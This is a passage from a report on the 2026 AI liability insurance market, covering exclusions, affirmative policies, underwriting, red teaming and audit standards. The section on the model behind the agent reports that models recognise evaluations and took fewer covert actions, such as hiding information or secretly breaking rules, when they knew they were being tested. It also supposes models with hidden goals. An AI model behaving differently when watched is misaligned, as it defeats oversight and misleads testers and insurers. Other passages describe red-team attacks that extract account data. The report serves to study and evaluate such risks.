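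The market was still divided at the end of 2026. In September most insurers' policies still did not mention AI (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). By November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies (Lucas, 2026, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). On 2 December the cyber insurer Coalition instead announced endorsements that confirm and expand its cover for AI (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Markets/Coverages*). Many business policies renew on 1 January, so insurers will soon have another chance to attach the forms they have filed.

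### What "arising out of" means

All four exclusions in the table use the phrase "arising out of", and much of the coming litigation will probably be about how broadly it applies. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* gives the example of an error in a construction drawing made with AI. A member of the project team checks and approves the drawing, and the structure later fails. The insurer can argue that the resulting injuries arose out of generative AI, while the builder can argue that they arose out of a careless check, the kind of human mistake that general liability insurance has always covered.

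If the insurer is right, having a person review the drawing does not get the builder cover. The builder may even have a reason to keep poor records of its AI use, since good records would help the insurer refuse a claim. The law firm Lathrop GPM points out that using another company's AI tool might not get the builder cover either.

Policyholders have some strong arguments against AI exclusions. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, from Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog for insurance buyers, explains that American courts read exclusions narrowly and settle doubts against the insurer. A court may therefore reject an exclusion if the injury could have happened without the AI.

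Liability insurers usually also have a duty to defend, which means paying for the policyholder's lawyers. If a lawsuit blames both the AI drawing and rotten timber, the timber claim may be enough to make the insurer defend the whole case. The insurer might still avoid paying damages for the drawing, but legal costs alone can be large.

Another argument is that an exclusion can't "swallow" the cover a customer paid for. If a company uses AI in its marketing, hiring, deliveries and customer service, almost any claim against it could involve AI. A broad reading of the exclusion would then make the company's policy nearly worthless. This argument should get stronger as businesses use AI for more of their work. Nick Studer, who leads Marsh's risk business, said that for many existing risks it would be "impossible to unbundle" AI from the causes of a loss.

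The new forms may also help people with claims under old policies. PropertyCasualty360 explains that ISO added the exclusions to clarify that general liability insurance was never meant to cover generative AI, but it also says that attaching them will generally reduce coverage. A policyholder's lawyer can cite that reduction to argue that a 2023 policy without an exclusion probably covered AI, because otherwise insurers wouldn't have needed one in 2026.

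Berkley's wording is harder for policyholders to avoid because it applies to "actual or alleged" use of AI. CSIS notes that the insurer can invoke it if a plaintiff merely alleges that AI was involved, however weakly. As of July, no leading case had shown how judges would read any of these exclusions, according to Alana McMullin, a Lathrop GPM partner quoted by Insurance Journal.

### Exclusions as a signal

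Lam defends exclusions by arguing that insurers might refuse to cover a client at all if they couldn't exclude a risk they can't price. A builder whose policy has an AI exclusion is still insured if someone falls off a ladder. This is a reasonable argument for having the forms available, but it doesn't justify attaching them to every policy.

When many insurers exclude the same risk, other businesses learn that experts can't price it, but not which firms are careful. CSIS calls the result "regulating by withdrawal", since the insurer sets no safety standard that a firm could meet to get its cover back.

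A blanket exclusion can still improve a firm's incentives. In the earlier example of a thousand firms, half are careful, each with an expected AI loss of $2,000 a year, and half are careless, each with an expected loss of $8,000. The insurer pays for these losses under silent coverage, but with an exclusion each firm pays for its own, so a careless firm could save $6,000 a year on average by becoming careful.

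That works only if the firm knows about the exclusion and can afford the loss. A firm without the assets to pay a judgment would save much less by becoming careful, and its victims would not receive the money that silent coverage might have paid.

An exclusion that firms can buy back after passing an inspection could do more. Suppose the insurer excludes AI from all thousand policies, then offers to restore the cover for $4,000 a year to any firm that passes. Without an inspection, careless firms would be the most eager to buy. Now suppose every firm applies, all the careful ones pass, and the inspector passes one careless firm in five. The insurer then covers 600 firms with an average expected loss of $3,000, which leaves $1,000 per covered firm for inspections and other costs. A customer who learns that a firm has bought back its AI cover can raise their estimate of the chance that the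 firm is careful from one in two to five in six.

The result depends heavily on the inspection. If the inspection is just a questionnaire that four in five careless firms can pass, the average expected loss rises to about $4,700 and the insurer loses money at the same price. The customer's estimate falls to only five in nine.

Insuraviews expects some insurers to keep blanket exclusions and others to restore cover for AI use that firms disclose and auditors can check. *“A-Eye” on Coverage*, written for policyholders by the law firm Jones Day, suggests asking insurers to delete the exclusion, or to exempt incidental uses of AI and ordinary negligence. A large client may win these changes because the insurer wants its business, so a policy without an AI exclusion could reflect the client's bargaining power as easily as good safeguards.

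## The AI policies now on sale

A business whose ordinary policies exclude AI, or never mention it, can buy affirmative coverage, which explicitly insures specified AI losses. Performance insurance pays when an AI system misses a measured standard. Standalone liability insurance pays when someone sues over what the system did. A business can also add an AI clause to a policy it already has. Start-ups sell much of this cover as managing general agents, which design and sell policies while insurers supply the money for claims.

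### Insuring an error rate

Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, has sold performance insurance under the name aiSure since 2018. The first aiSure policy covered a fraud-detection model, according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A typical buyer is a company selling an AI system to customers who doubt it will work.

The vendor and the insurer first agree on what to measure, such as the share of fraudulent payments the model misses. Munich Re examines how the vendor built the model and uses its past results to estimate how often it will fall short. The vendor then guarantees in writing that it will pay the customer if the model misses the target, and Munich Re covers that payment. Mosaic, an insurer that sells aiSure cover to AI vendors, sets the threshold separately for each system, its head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette.

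Suppose a vendor guarantees an error rate of at most 5% over 10,000 cases, or 500 errors, and promises the customer $200 for each error beyond that. If the measured rate is 7%, the customer receives $40,000 for the 200 extra errors. If the rate is 4.9%, the customer receives nothing for the 490 errors.

Chance alone will cause some payments. If errors are independent, a system with a true error rate of exactly 5% will make more than 500 errors in nearly half of all batches, but usually only a few more, so the average payment is about $1,700 per batch. With a true rate of 4.5%, the average is only about $11. If the true rate rises to 7%, the average is $40,000. The insurer's main worry is therefore that the system will get worse after the sale, perhaps because fraudsters change their methods.

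Nobody has to sue or prove negligence to collect on a performance policy, so every fee the bank's voice agent misquoted in the earlier example could count toward a claim. The insurer would pay the bank, though, and the callers would get some of the money only if the bank chose to refund them.

Businesses can also insure AI systems they use themselves. Munich Re gives the example of a carmaker whose AI does the final quality check and might start letting substandard cars through. In another example, a bank replaces its property valuers with its own model, and Munich Re pays for mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. Such claims are harder to settle than claims based on an error rate, because somebody has to decide what a human would have done.

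An AI warranty may pay much less than the customer loses. Armilla, a start-up that tested AI models, began offering warranties in 2023 with backing from Swiss Re, Greenlight Re and Chaucer. Armilla (2023) announced that buyers would get back the licence fee if a product missed its targets. One of its first clients, BUDDI AI, guaranteed hospitals that it would code over 70% of patient charts automatically at 95% accuracy. If a hospital paid $100,000 for such a system and lost $600,000 through its errors, it would recover only the $100,000.

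Performance policies also exclude many kinds of loss. Mosaic's policy leaves outages, data breaches and negligent deployment to the vendor's other insurance, according to Coverager's *Mosaic Insurance partners with Munich Re*.

For safety, the larger gap is rare disasters. Munich Re's *aiSure™* page describes the cover as suited to frequent, small losses. The careless vendor in the first section makes a serious error once in 100,000 calls, so a batch of 10,000 calls would usually contain none, and its agent could meet a 5% target as easily as the careful vendor's. A policy could set a target only for serious errors, but measuring those would take hundreds of thousands of calls. Performance insurance therefore works best for ordinary quality, which customers can already partly judge.

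### Insuring against lawsuits

Armilla moved into liability insurance in April 2025. Chaucer (2025), which developed the policy with Armilla, linked the move to demand for broader protection than a warranty gives. The policy is available to US companies and pays their legal costs and any damages when a third party sues them over an AI failure.

The policy still resembled a warranty, because it covered a mistake only if the insurer judged that the AI had performed worse than expected, according to Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a reposted Financial Times article. It could pay out if a chatbot fell from 95% correct answers to 85%. Armilla said the policy would have covered Air Canada's loss if the airline's chatbot had performed worse than expected.

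Paying only when a system makes more errors than the insurer expected is an odd way to insure against lawsuits. A chatbot that gives a million answers a year and gets 95% of them right will give 50,000 wrong ones. If the insurer expected that rate, the company might have no cover for a lawsuit over any of them. The trigger protects the insurer from vendors who knowingly sell bad systems, but a careful vendor mostly fears a single terrible answer from a system that is otherwise working normally.

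Armilla's newer terms look broader. In January 2026 it raised its limit and began to advertise "all risks" cover. Armilla (2026) lists claims over false answers, defamation, leaked data, damaged property and wrong decisions by agents, as well as investigations under AI laws. But Armilla's *Protecting AI Pioneers with Affirmative Insurance* still ties five of its six sample areas of cover to an AI system's underperformance. A buyer would have to read the full policy to learn whether an error is covered when the system's error rate is no higher than expected.

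Testudo, a start-up, launched a policy in January 2026 that covers companies using generative AI against third-party claims over what the AI produces. The legal claim itself triggers the cover. Testudo told American Banker, for its article *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings*, that its cover aligns with the Verisk exclusion. A shop that lost its cover for chatbot defamation because its insurer added a Verisk exclusion could buy similar cover from Testudo.

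CSIS describes Testudo's policy as claims-made, meaning it covers claims made while the policy is in force. If a company's chatbot gives bad advice in 2026 and the victim sues in 2028, the company needs a policy in 2028 to be covered. If the insurer has become worried about old mistakes by then, it can raise the price or refuse to renew.

AIUC, the start-up where Trout works, arranges cover for AI agents that have passed tests against its own standard, AIUC-1. The voice company ElevenLabs says it was the first to go live with one of these policies. It says businesses can now insure against, for example, an agent telling a customer something false.

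Besides leaving out the policyholder's own losses, some AI liability policies may exclude faults in the underlying model. Trout and colleagues recommend this exclusion for now, because one fault in a popular model could cause losses under many policies at once. The exclusion could remove much of the cover for a vendor that rents its model from OpenAI. It would also cause disputes, because without good logs it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the vendor's setup caused a false answer.

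The way a policy counts claims can matter just as much. Suppose a company's AI agent gives the same false answer to 100 customers, each of whom loses $20,000, and the company's policy has a $25,000 deductible per claim. If these are 100 separate claims, each is below the deductible and the company pays the whole $2 million. If they are one claim, the company pays $25,000 and the insurer pays the other $1,975,000, if the policy's limit is high enough. After 11 September 2001, billions of dollars depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies specify in advance whether similar errors caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss.

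### Adding AI to an existing policy

In October 2024 the insurer AXA XL introduced a generative AI clause for its cyber policy. According to CSIS, it covers violations of the EU's AI Act, infringement of usage rights and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from. The clause applies only to policyholders developing or deploying their own generative models, so it doesn't cover a bank that answers customers with ChatGPT. Far more businesses use another company's AI than build their own, but CSIS explains that an insurer can check training data and testing much more easily at a company that controls the model.

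A clause saves the buyer from finding a new insurer, and the insurer behind the main policy pays the claims. But the AI cover often has its own, much lower limit. In the article that Armilla reposted, a Lockton broker said a technology policy with a $5 million limit might allow only $25,000 for AI liability. Lockton also sells Armilla's policies, so the broker had a reason to pick a striking example.

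Other insurers have added AI cover more widely. CSIS reports that CFC added it to seven lines of insurance in June 2026. In September, CFC also added it to its intellectual property policy, after the insurer Beazley had launched affirmative AI coverage, according to *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026).

If a company has both a cyber policy and an AI policy, each insurer may tell it to claim from the other. Chaucer and Armilla now sell the two together and have agreed in advance which policy pays for what, according to Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage*. For example, Chaucer's cyber policy covers data breaches and outages, while Armilla's policy covers liability for what the AI does.

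### The market from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 the specialist products were mainly performance guarantees. The British broker Superscript (2023) began offering aiSure in May, and Armilla launched its warranty in September. Armilla's *Unveiling the Quasi-Regulatory Landscape* (2025), a reposted overview from the broker WTW, reports that the start-up insurer Vouch added AI cover for other start-ups in 2024 and that Relm Insurance announced three AI policies in January 2025. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors.

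More insurers have since agreed to pay the start-ups' claims. Testudo could offer limits of up to $8.5 million at launch, according to Insurance Insider's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd’s*, and the limit rose when Atrium and QBE joined Apollo, its first backer. AIUC's figure in the table comes from Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*.

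| Policy | What it insures | Highest announced limit | Who supplies the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiSure through Mosaic | Performance | €15 million | Mosaic, in partnership with Munich Re |
| Armilla | Liability | $25 million | Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex |
| Testudo | Liability | $9.25 million | Apollo, Atrium and QBE |
| AIUC | AI agents | $50 million | Large insurers that AIUC did not name at launch |

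These limits would be enough for most of the losses described so far, but not the largest. Even $50 million is less than half of what Wolf River Electric says Google's false summaries cost it. Trout and colleagues estimate that current limits are a tenth to a hundredth of what the biggest users of AI will need, and call the policies expensive and often narrow.

New sellers were still entering the market in late 2026. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). In November, Cowbell announced a standalone policy for smaller American businesses that use agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

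### A venture that gave up

Two would-be founders, Flo and Rudolf, spent a month planning an AI insurance company, then published their reasons for dropping the idea. They wanted to cover AI systems that do legal work. Lawyers carry insurance against their own mistakes, but it may not apply when an AI does the work and no lawyer checks it.

The founders had a plausible way to set a price. Legal experts would count the serious mistakes in samples of AI and human work, and the founders would raise the AI's count to allow for mistakes the experts might have missed. If the AI still did no worse than the lawyers, its insurance would be priced at the lawyers' rate. A new company could then have based its prices on the claims records that insurers already have for lawyers.

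Demand was mixed. In the founders' 20 interviews with potential customers, several legal AI companies wanted a policy, and some would have paid for one immediately. At least one needed it mainly because a contract required it. Others had a person checking everything the AI did, so their existing insurance probably applied. Many said a public failure would mainly damage their reputation, which an insurance payment wouldn't repair.

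The founders stopped because they couldn't find anyone to fund claims. A new insurer can't safely fund them itself. In their example, an insurer sells ten £100 flood policies, each with a one in ten chance of a £600 claim. It expects to make a profit, but has about a 26% chance of owing more than it collected. The founders therefore needed a reinsurer. Finding one normally takes a new company six to 24 months, and they had decided to go ahead only if they could do it in clearly less than six. They had no contacts in the industry and no claims history for AI, the evidence reinsurers trust most.

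Armilla's chief executive says the company can estimate a model's chance of failure without years of claims data (Thaler, 2025, *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure*). Even so, Armilla did not launch its liability policy until 2025. It had gone through a Lloyd's start-up programme in 2023 and, with Chaucer as its sponsor, won permission in 2024 to write policies for Lloyd's insurers. A new insurer with a better way of judging AI safety would probably face a similar wait, because it would first have to convince a company with enough capital that the method works.

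### Sales and claims

The best public evidence that businesses buy AI insurance comes from a few named customers. ElevenLabs announced its policy without giving the limit, premium or insurer. Munich Re lists a dozen customers and partners, and Armilla's *AI Insurance Tailored to Your Needs* quotes several companies that bought warranties. Adding up these lists wouldn't give a reliable total, because MKIII, which sells a loan-decision model to credit unions, appears on both.

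There seem to be no public totals for AI policies sold, premiums collected or claims paid. Munich Re has sold AI insurance for eight years, but its product page lists no payouts. Trout and colleagues want regulators to make insurers report how many AI policies they have in force, the premiums they collect and the share of those premiums paid out in claims. American regulators already collect similar figures for cyber insurance. Until some claims become public, a buyer can't tell how strictly an insurer will interpret a word like "underperformance".

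Forecasts of the market's size differ enormously. The consulting firm Deloitte predicted worldwide premiums of up to $4.7 billion by 2032, with growth of 80% a year, which implies about $77 million in 2025. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Goldman that insurance for AI agents would be a $500 billion market by 2030, more than a hundred times Deloitte's figure and two years sooner. Kvist's company would benefit if investors and insurers believed his forecast.

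Surveys suggest strong demand, but respondents can say they want insurance without having to buy it. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, asked 600 corporate insurance buyers about generative AI, and nine in ten indicated a need for dedicated cover. The legal AI companies that offered to pay Flo and Rudolf at once are better evidence of demand, although there were only a few of them.

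Contracts that require AI insurance would be better evidence. Armilla says large customers increasingly ask for proof of AI cover before they sign, but it sells that cover and has not published how many contracts require it. Kvist told VentureBeat that AIUC helped the customer-service company Ada win a contract with one of the five largest social media companies. Kvist said the customer's confidence came from AIUC's independent testing of Ada's agent.

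## How underwriters inspect an AI system

Underwriting is deciding whether to insure an applicant, on what terms and at what price. Suppose the careful vendor from the first section applies for liability cover because the bank won't sign without it. The vendor's voice agent answers questions about accounts and can refund fees. The insurer has to find out about the filter, the paid testers and the human backup, which the bank couldn't see in the demonstration.

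Trout and colleagues give the fullest public account of what an underwriter should ask and test, though much of it describes how they think insurers should work rather than how most work now. Trout, who led the report, and three of the co-authors work for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and maintains AIUC-1, one of the standards the report compares.

### The application

The application starts with facts about the deployment. The underwriter asks whether the agent deals with customers or only with staff, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how often a person steps in, and whether it works with other agents. These facts matter because the same software can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. Trout and colleagues contrast an agent that trades for a brokerage with one that summarises documents inside a law firm.

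Some of the answers give a rough idea of how bad a failure could get. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, submitted to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggests recording the largest transaction an agent can make, how fast it can make transactions, and how long staff would need to catch and reverse a mistake. If the voice agent can refund up to $200 a call, takes 300 calls an hour and could go wrong for four hours before anyone noticed, it could give away $240,000. Cutting the refund limit to $50 would reduce that to $60,000. An underwriter can easily check the limit because it is a software setting.

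Trout and colleagues think questions about people may be among the most useful. The underwriter should learn who is responsible for AI risk, what powers they have, and whether they can explain the safeguards. The underwriter can test their knowledge with the "rule of two", which says that an agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted input, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. The bank's agent has all three, since it listens to anyone who calls, reads account records and refunds fees. A caller who tricked it might get another customer's details. A competent manager should be able to say what prevents this, for example that the agent can't access an account until a separate system has verified the caller.

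The vendor also supplies records. techUK, a British technology trade association, explains in *Understanding AI Insurance and the role it plays in AI Assurance* (2025) that insurers want evidence that a company has validated its system, monitors it and can respond to incidents. Trout and colleagues also list access permissions, logs of incidents and near misses, and figures on how often human reviewers overrule the agent.

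Incident logs and approval records are easy to misread. An empty incident log could mean that the agent is safe or that nobody is checking. A reviewer who approved all of last month's 10,000 refunds may not have read them. To check whether the log is complete, an underwriter could compare it with recordings of 50 randomly chosen calls.

Many AI systems write out their reasoning, but AIUC warns that this text may not reflect the steps the model took. It instead recommends logs of what the agent did, including the tools it used, the permissions it relied on and any human approvals.

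For most applicants, underwriters review only paperwork or don't inspect the AI at all. Joerg Proeve, a consultant to insurers, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that most AI underwriting covers only governance, such as who approves a new system. Technology companies can also add AI to an ordinary professional liability policy without the insurer checking the AI. The insurer then bases the premium on the company's revenue, staff numbers, industry and past claims.

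Governance questions still have some value. CSIS reports that Beazley's underwriters now ask them as a condition of cover. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that every insurer should do the same instead of excluding AI. But CSIS points out that insurers can't see whether clients have the controls they describe. Proeve has the same worry, because applicants for cyber insurance often claimed safeguards they hadn't set up properly.

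### Four kinds of test

An underwriter who doesn't want to rely only on the vendor's claims can test the agent or ask for someone else's test results. Trout and colleagues describe four kinds of test, each suited to a different question.

A benchmark compares AI systems by giving them all the same questions. An underwriter might use one to screen out a weak model. But a high score for general knowledge is weak evidence that an agent will quote a particular bank's fees correctly.

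A performance evaluation estimates how often a system fails at its own job. Testers might make 2,000 realistic calls about the bank's fees and check every answer. If 30 are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 1% and 2%. This estimate holds only if the test calls resemble real ones. If the testers are all polite and speak clearly, it will be too low.

Red teaming shows how badly a system can fail when somebody tries to break it. A tester might pose as a customer's husband and keep asking for the customer's balance. Trout and colleagues recommend long conversations, because a model that refuses at first may comply by the tenth message. A single successful attack shows that the agent can leak account details, but it doesn't show how often criminals will try.

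Fault injection, also known as chaos testing, shows whether a system can contain a failure in one of its parts. An engineer might feed the agent a corrupted account balance, or cut the connection to the human team just as a caller asks for help. A well-built system would detect the fault and stop. The test matters most where several agents work together, since one agent's false output can become another's input.

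What testers can find also depends on what the vendor lets them see. A tester who can only phone the agent will learn less than one who can also read its instructions and logs. AIUC points out that testing the underlying model alone can't establish whether the whole deployment is under control, because the vendor adds its own instructions, tools and permissions.

### Repairs, monitoring and renewal

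Suppose the red team persuades the agent to refund a fee that the bank never charged. Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of auditing, with time for repairs in between. In the second round, testers should try the original attack and variations on it, in case the vendor has blocked only the original wording. Under this scheme, a vendor that leaves the problem unfixed would face different premiums or lose its cover at renewal.

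Certification under AIUC-1 follows a similar pattern. Schellman, the first audit firm authorised to assess companies against the standard, describes the process in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). AIUC looks for gaps, helps the vendor fix them, and then runs the technical tests. An auditor reviews the evidence. The process usually takes four to eight weeks.

The agent may change soon after it is tested. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. If a vendor updates its agent every two weeks and testers examine it every 13 weeks, the latest test describes the current version for only about two weeks in each quarter.

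Retesting everything after each update would be very expensive. AIUC proposes a list of changes that should prompt a new check, including a different model, new tools, higher transaction limits and a new group of customers. Testers would repeat only the tests affected by the change. If the vendor raised the refund limit from $200 to $2,000, they would need to retest the payment controls but probably not how well the agent explains mortgage rates.

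The company that supplies the underlying model could help the insurer monitor the vendor. It can see which version the vendor is using, whether the vendor has turned on the supplier's content filter, and how often it blocks something. It may also be able to see that an agent insured to answer questions about fees has started giving investment advice. Trout and colleagues hope insurers will partner with model suppliers to get this information, as cyber insurers have done with cloud companies. An insurer could then find out before a claim that a vendor had switched off a required filter.

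By renewal, the underwriter has a year of records to compare with the original application. Suppose the vendor said its AI agent would pass one call in 20 to a person, but the logs show one in 200. The agent may have improved, or the vendor may have cut staff. The underwriter should find out which before offering the same terms.

### Four standards on hallucination

With a shared standard, insurers can avoid designing a new inspection for every applicant. Trout and colleagues compare how four standards handle hallucination, in which an AI system states something false as if it were true.

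ISO 42001 comes from the International Organization for Standardization, and the AI Risk Management Framework comes from NIST, a US government agency. STAR for AI is a programme of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

| Standard | What it asks for on hallucination | Is there a test to pass? | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | Doesn't mention it, but vendors must define and document their own checks | Vendors must test reliability, but there is no set score | Every few years, probably five |
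| NIST's framework | Recommends ways to measure and reduce it | No, the framework is voluntary and has no certificate | Every few years |
| STAR for AI | Has a general control for invalid outputs, but no set method | Vendors must test reliability, but there is no set score | Unknown |
| AIUC-1 | Requires specific safeguards and outside tests | Yes, according to Trout and colleagues | Every quarter |

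Suppose the bank's agent misquotes 3% of fees. To get an ISO 42001 certificate, the vendor would have to show that it has a process for checking the agent. It could measure the 3%, decide that this error rate was acceptable, write down its reasons and still pass. So the certificate is evidence about the vendor's management, and the bank would learn little from it about fees. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains that the certificate lasts three years, with an audit each year.

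AIUC-1 is much more specific, calling for safeguards such as a filter that compares the agent's answers with source documents, and citations that users can check. One of its controls, as reproduced online in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, requires outside experts to test for hallucinations at least every three months.

What counts as passing is less clear. Trout and colleagues say vendors must reach set scores to be certified, but the copied control requires only a report and a record of repairs. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, notes that AIUC has published no procedure for a certified agent that fails a quarterly test. A bank that relies on the certificate should ask what score is required, what the agent's latest result was and what happens if it fails.

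ISO 42001 and NIST's framework also have advantages. They apply to almost any kind of machine learning and don't need constant revision, while AIUC-1 is more burdensome and changes four times a year. Trout and colleagues disclose AIUC's interest and say they relied only on the published text of each standard. The co-authors from outside AIUC take no position on whether AIUC-1 is better. The comparison makes a good case that AIUC-1 requires more on hallucination, but it doesn't test whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

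### What testing reveals

Red-team testing can distinguish the careful vendor from the careless one much faster than a customer's trial can. Ordinary test calls would rarely catch a serious error from either agent, but attacks reveal more. If one attack in 50 succeeds against the careless vendor's agent and one in 500 against the careful vendor's, a red team that attacks each agent 5,000 times would succeed about 100 times against the first and ten times against the second. AIUC-1 certification involves thousands of such scenarios, according to Schellman (2026).

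Estimating how many claims to expect is much harder. The careful vendor's agent takes two million calls a year. If one call in 10,000 is a real attack, the agent faces 200 attacks a year and fails about once every two and a half years. If one call in 1,000 is an attack, it fails four times a year. The red team's results are the same in both cases, so the insurer can use them to rank the two vendors but not to predict what either will cost in claims.

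There is little public evidence that test scores predict insurance losses. Proeve notes that a system's measured hallucination rate changes with the questions, the evaluator, the model version and the business setting. It has seen no public demonstration that connects a score to the frequency and cost of claims. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re wrote in June 2026 that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose".

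Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about tests. They argue that past claims will also be a poor guide, because they describe systems that companies have since replaced, while a test measures the system now in use. That is a good reason to use tests, but even the best available evidence can predict badly. To find out how well tests predict claims, insurers would have to compare the scores of many insured agents with their later claims, and so far there have been few claims.

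### The model behind the agent

Inspectors can check the safeguards around an agent fairly directly. They can request a $201 refund when the agent's limit is $200, or ask to speak to a person and see whether one answers. It is much harder to find out what the underlying model will do in rare situations, or whether it pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. A model might pass every test and still behave badly in a situation that no tester thought of.

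Models can also recognise some tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed AI models transcripts of tests and real conversations and asked which were tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. More capable models may well do better.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In 2025, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user, when they were aware of being tested. A good result in an obvious test could therefore make a model look safer than it is. Inspecting logs from real calls helps, but those logs contain only situations that have already come up.

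Some safeguards work whatever the model's aims are. If separate software blocks refunds above $200, it stops a larger one whether the agent was tricked, made a mistake or had a hidden goal. An insurer can therefore limit some losses without understanding the model. But a refund limit doesn't prevent bad advice, and it would be little help to an insurer covering the company that trains the model.

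Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out serious deception. The best current audits reach only the first level, and the top two aren't yet feasible. The proposed audits would also cover models that a company uses only internally, how it protects them from theft, and how its managers make safety decisions. A customer can see almost none of this, and an insurer would need far more access than it gets from an ordinary insurance application.

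The vendor's insurer may have no reason to inspect the underlying model. If its policy excludes faults in that model, finding them saves it no money. It will focus instead on the vendor's safeguards, which are also easier to test.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The vendor usually hires its own auditor. The security executive Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that vendors seeking AIUC-1 certification choose both the auditor and the agent to certify. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so a vendor could certify a simple agent that answers questions and then sell a bank one that also moves money. The bank should check that the audit report names the agent, model version and tools it is buying.

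Auditors also want to be hired again. Zeltser says that promises of a "fast and easy" process have damaged the credibility of SOC 2, a common security report for software companies, and that AIUC-1 auditors could come under the same pressure. Zeltser adds that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's safety and society controls. A vendor could write an emergency plan that its night staff have never read, or appoint a head of AI risk who has no power to delay a launch.

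Vendors can game technical tests as well. If a vendor knows the 200 questions about fees that testers will ask, it can add all 200 answers to the agent's instructions. The agent will then get a perfect score but be no better at answering callers' other questions. Testers can make this harder by keeping some questions secret and changing them often. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures, so that they aren't just confirming results the company selected.

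AIUC has a larger conflict of interest. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps vendors prepare, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies, whose fees came from the companies they rated, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. That experience is relevant, but AIUC still has an incentive to pass paying customers.

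AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses, but Mindgard points out that another insurer, reportedly Beazley, pays the claims. AIUC earns a commission on each policy and may earn more if claims are low. If it kept 20% of a $50,000 premium, for example, it would make $10,000 as soon as it certified and insured the vendor, while the insurer would pay a later $2 million claim. AIUC might then lose a bonus, and after several bad claims it could lose the insurer's backing, without which it has nothing to sell. So AIUC has a stake in its inspections, though a smaller one than a company that pays the claims itself.

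Several proposals would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. One, published by Tech Policy Press, would have a shared fund choose and pay the auditors. A report by Brundage and colleagues proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, and that an oversight body be able to revoke a bad auditor's accreditation. Two of the report's authors work for AIUC, which is itself in the insurance business. AIUC also helps fund Brundage's organisation, AVERI, according to Fortune (2026).

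Lawmakers are also considering private auditors. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would make the largest AI developers hire licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under this and similar plans, developers would typically choose and pay their own auditors. It proposes mandatory liability insurance instead.

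### Whether bad inspections cost the insurer enough

The argument for having insurers inspect AI systems is that bad inspections eventually cost them money, which gives them a reason to improve their methods. An insurer can compare its inspection reports with its claims, drop the tests that don't predict claims and stop accepting reports from lenient auditors. It also has a reason to avoid pointless requirements, which drive customers to its rivals.

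How well this works depends on how quickly the insurer can tell whether its inspection works. Suppose it covers 500 agents, and each has a 2% chance of a claim in a year if the inspection is worthless or a 1% chance if it works. The insurer should expect ten claims a year if the inspection is worthless and five if it works. But if claims are independent, an inspection that works will still have eight or more claims in about 13% of years, and a worthless one will have seven or fewer in about 22%. The insurer may need several years to tell the difference, and by then both the agents and the tests will have changed. It may never learn from claims whether the inspection works for disasters that happen once in decades.

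An insurer can also protect itself without inspecting an AI system well, by limiting what it pays or excluding the risks it understands least. Under a $1 million limit, it pays the same for a $1 million accident as for a $100 million one, so it gains nothing by checking for what could turn the smaller accident into the larger one. Limits and exclusions may be cheaper than a good red team, but they leave the risk to the public unchanged.

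Inspecting a client closely can create new liabilities for the insurer. Proeve, who used to work at a cyber insurance firm, explains that an insurer that finds a weakness in a client's network and does nothing about it could face a claim itself. The risk is greater with AI, because the weaknesses are harder to define and there may be no patch. Clients are also reluctant to share data, because they worry that an insurer will use it against them in a dispute over a claim.

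Proeve proposes an independent body that would collect the technical evidence and put it in a form underwriters could use, much as credit rating agencies do for lenders. To avoid the rating agencies' conflict of interest, the body would need funding from someone other than the vendors it rates. Insurers could pay for it jointly, since each would otherwise have to inspect many of the same models and tools.

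## How a premium is calculated and what safety work it rewards

Once an underwriter has inspected the vendor's voice agent, the insurer has to turn the findings into a price. Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for this:

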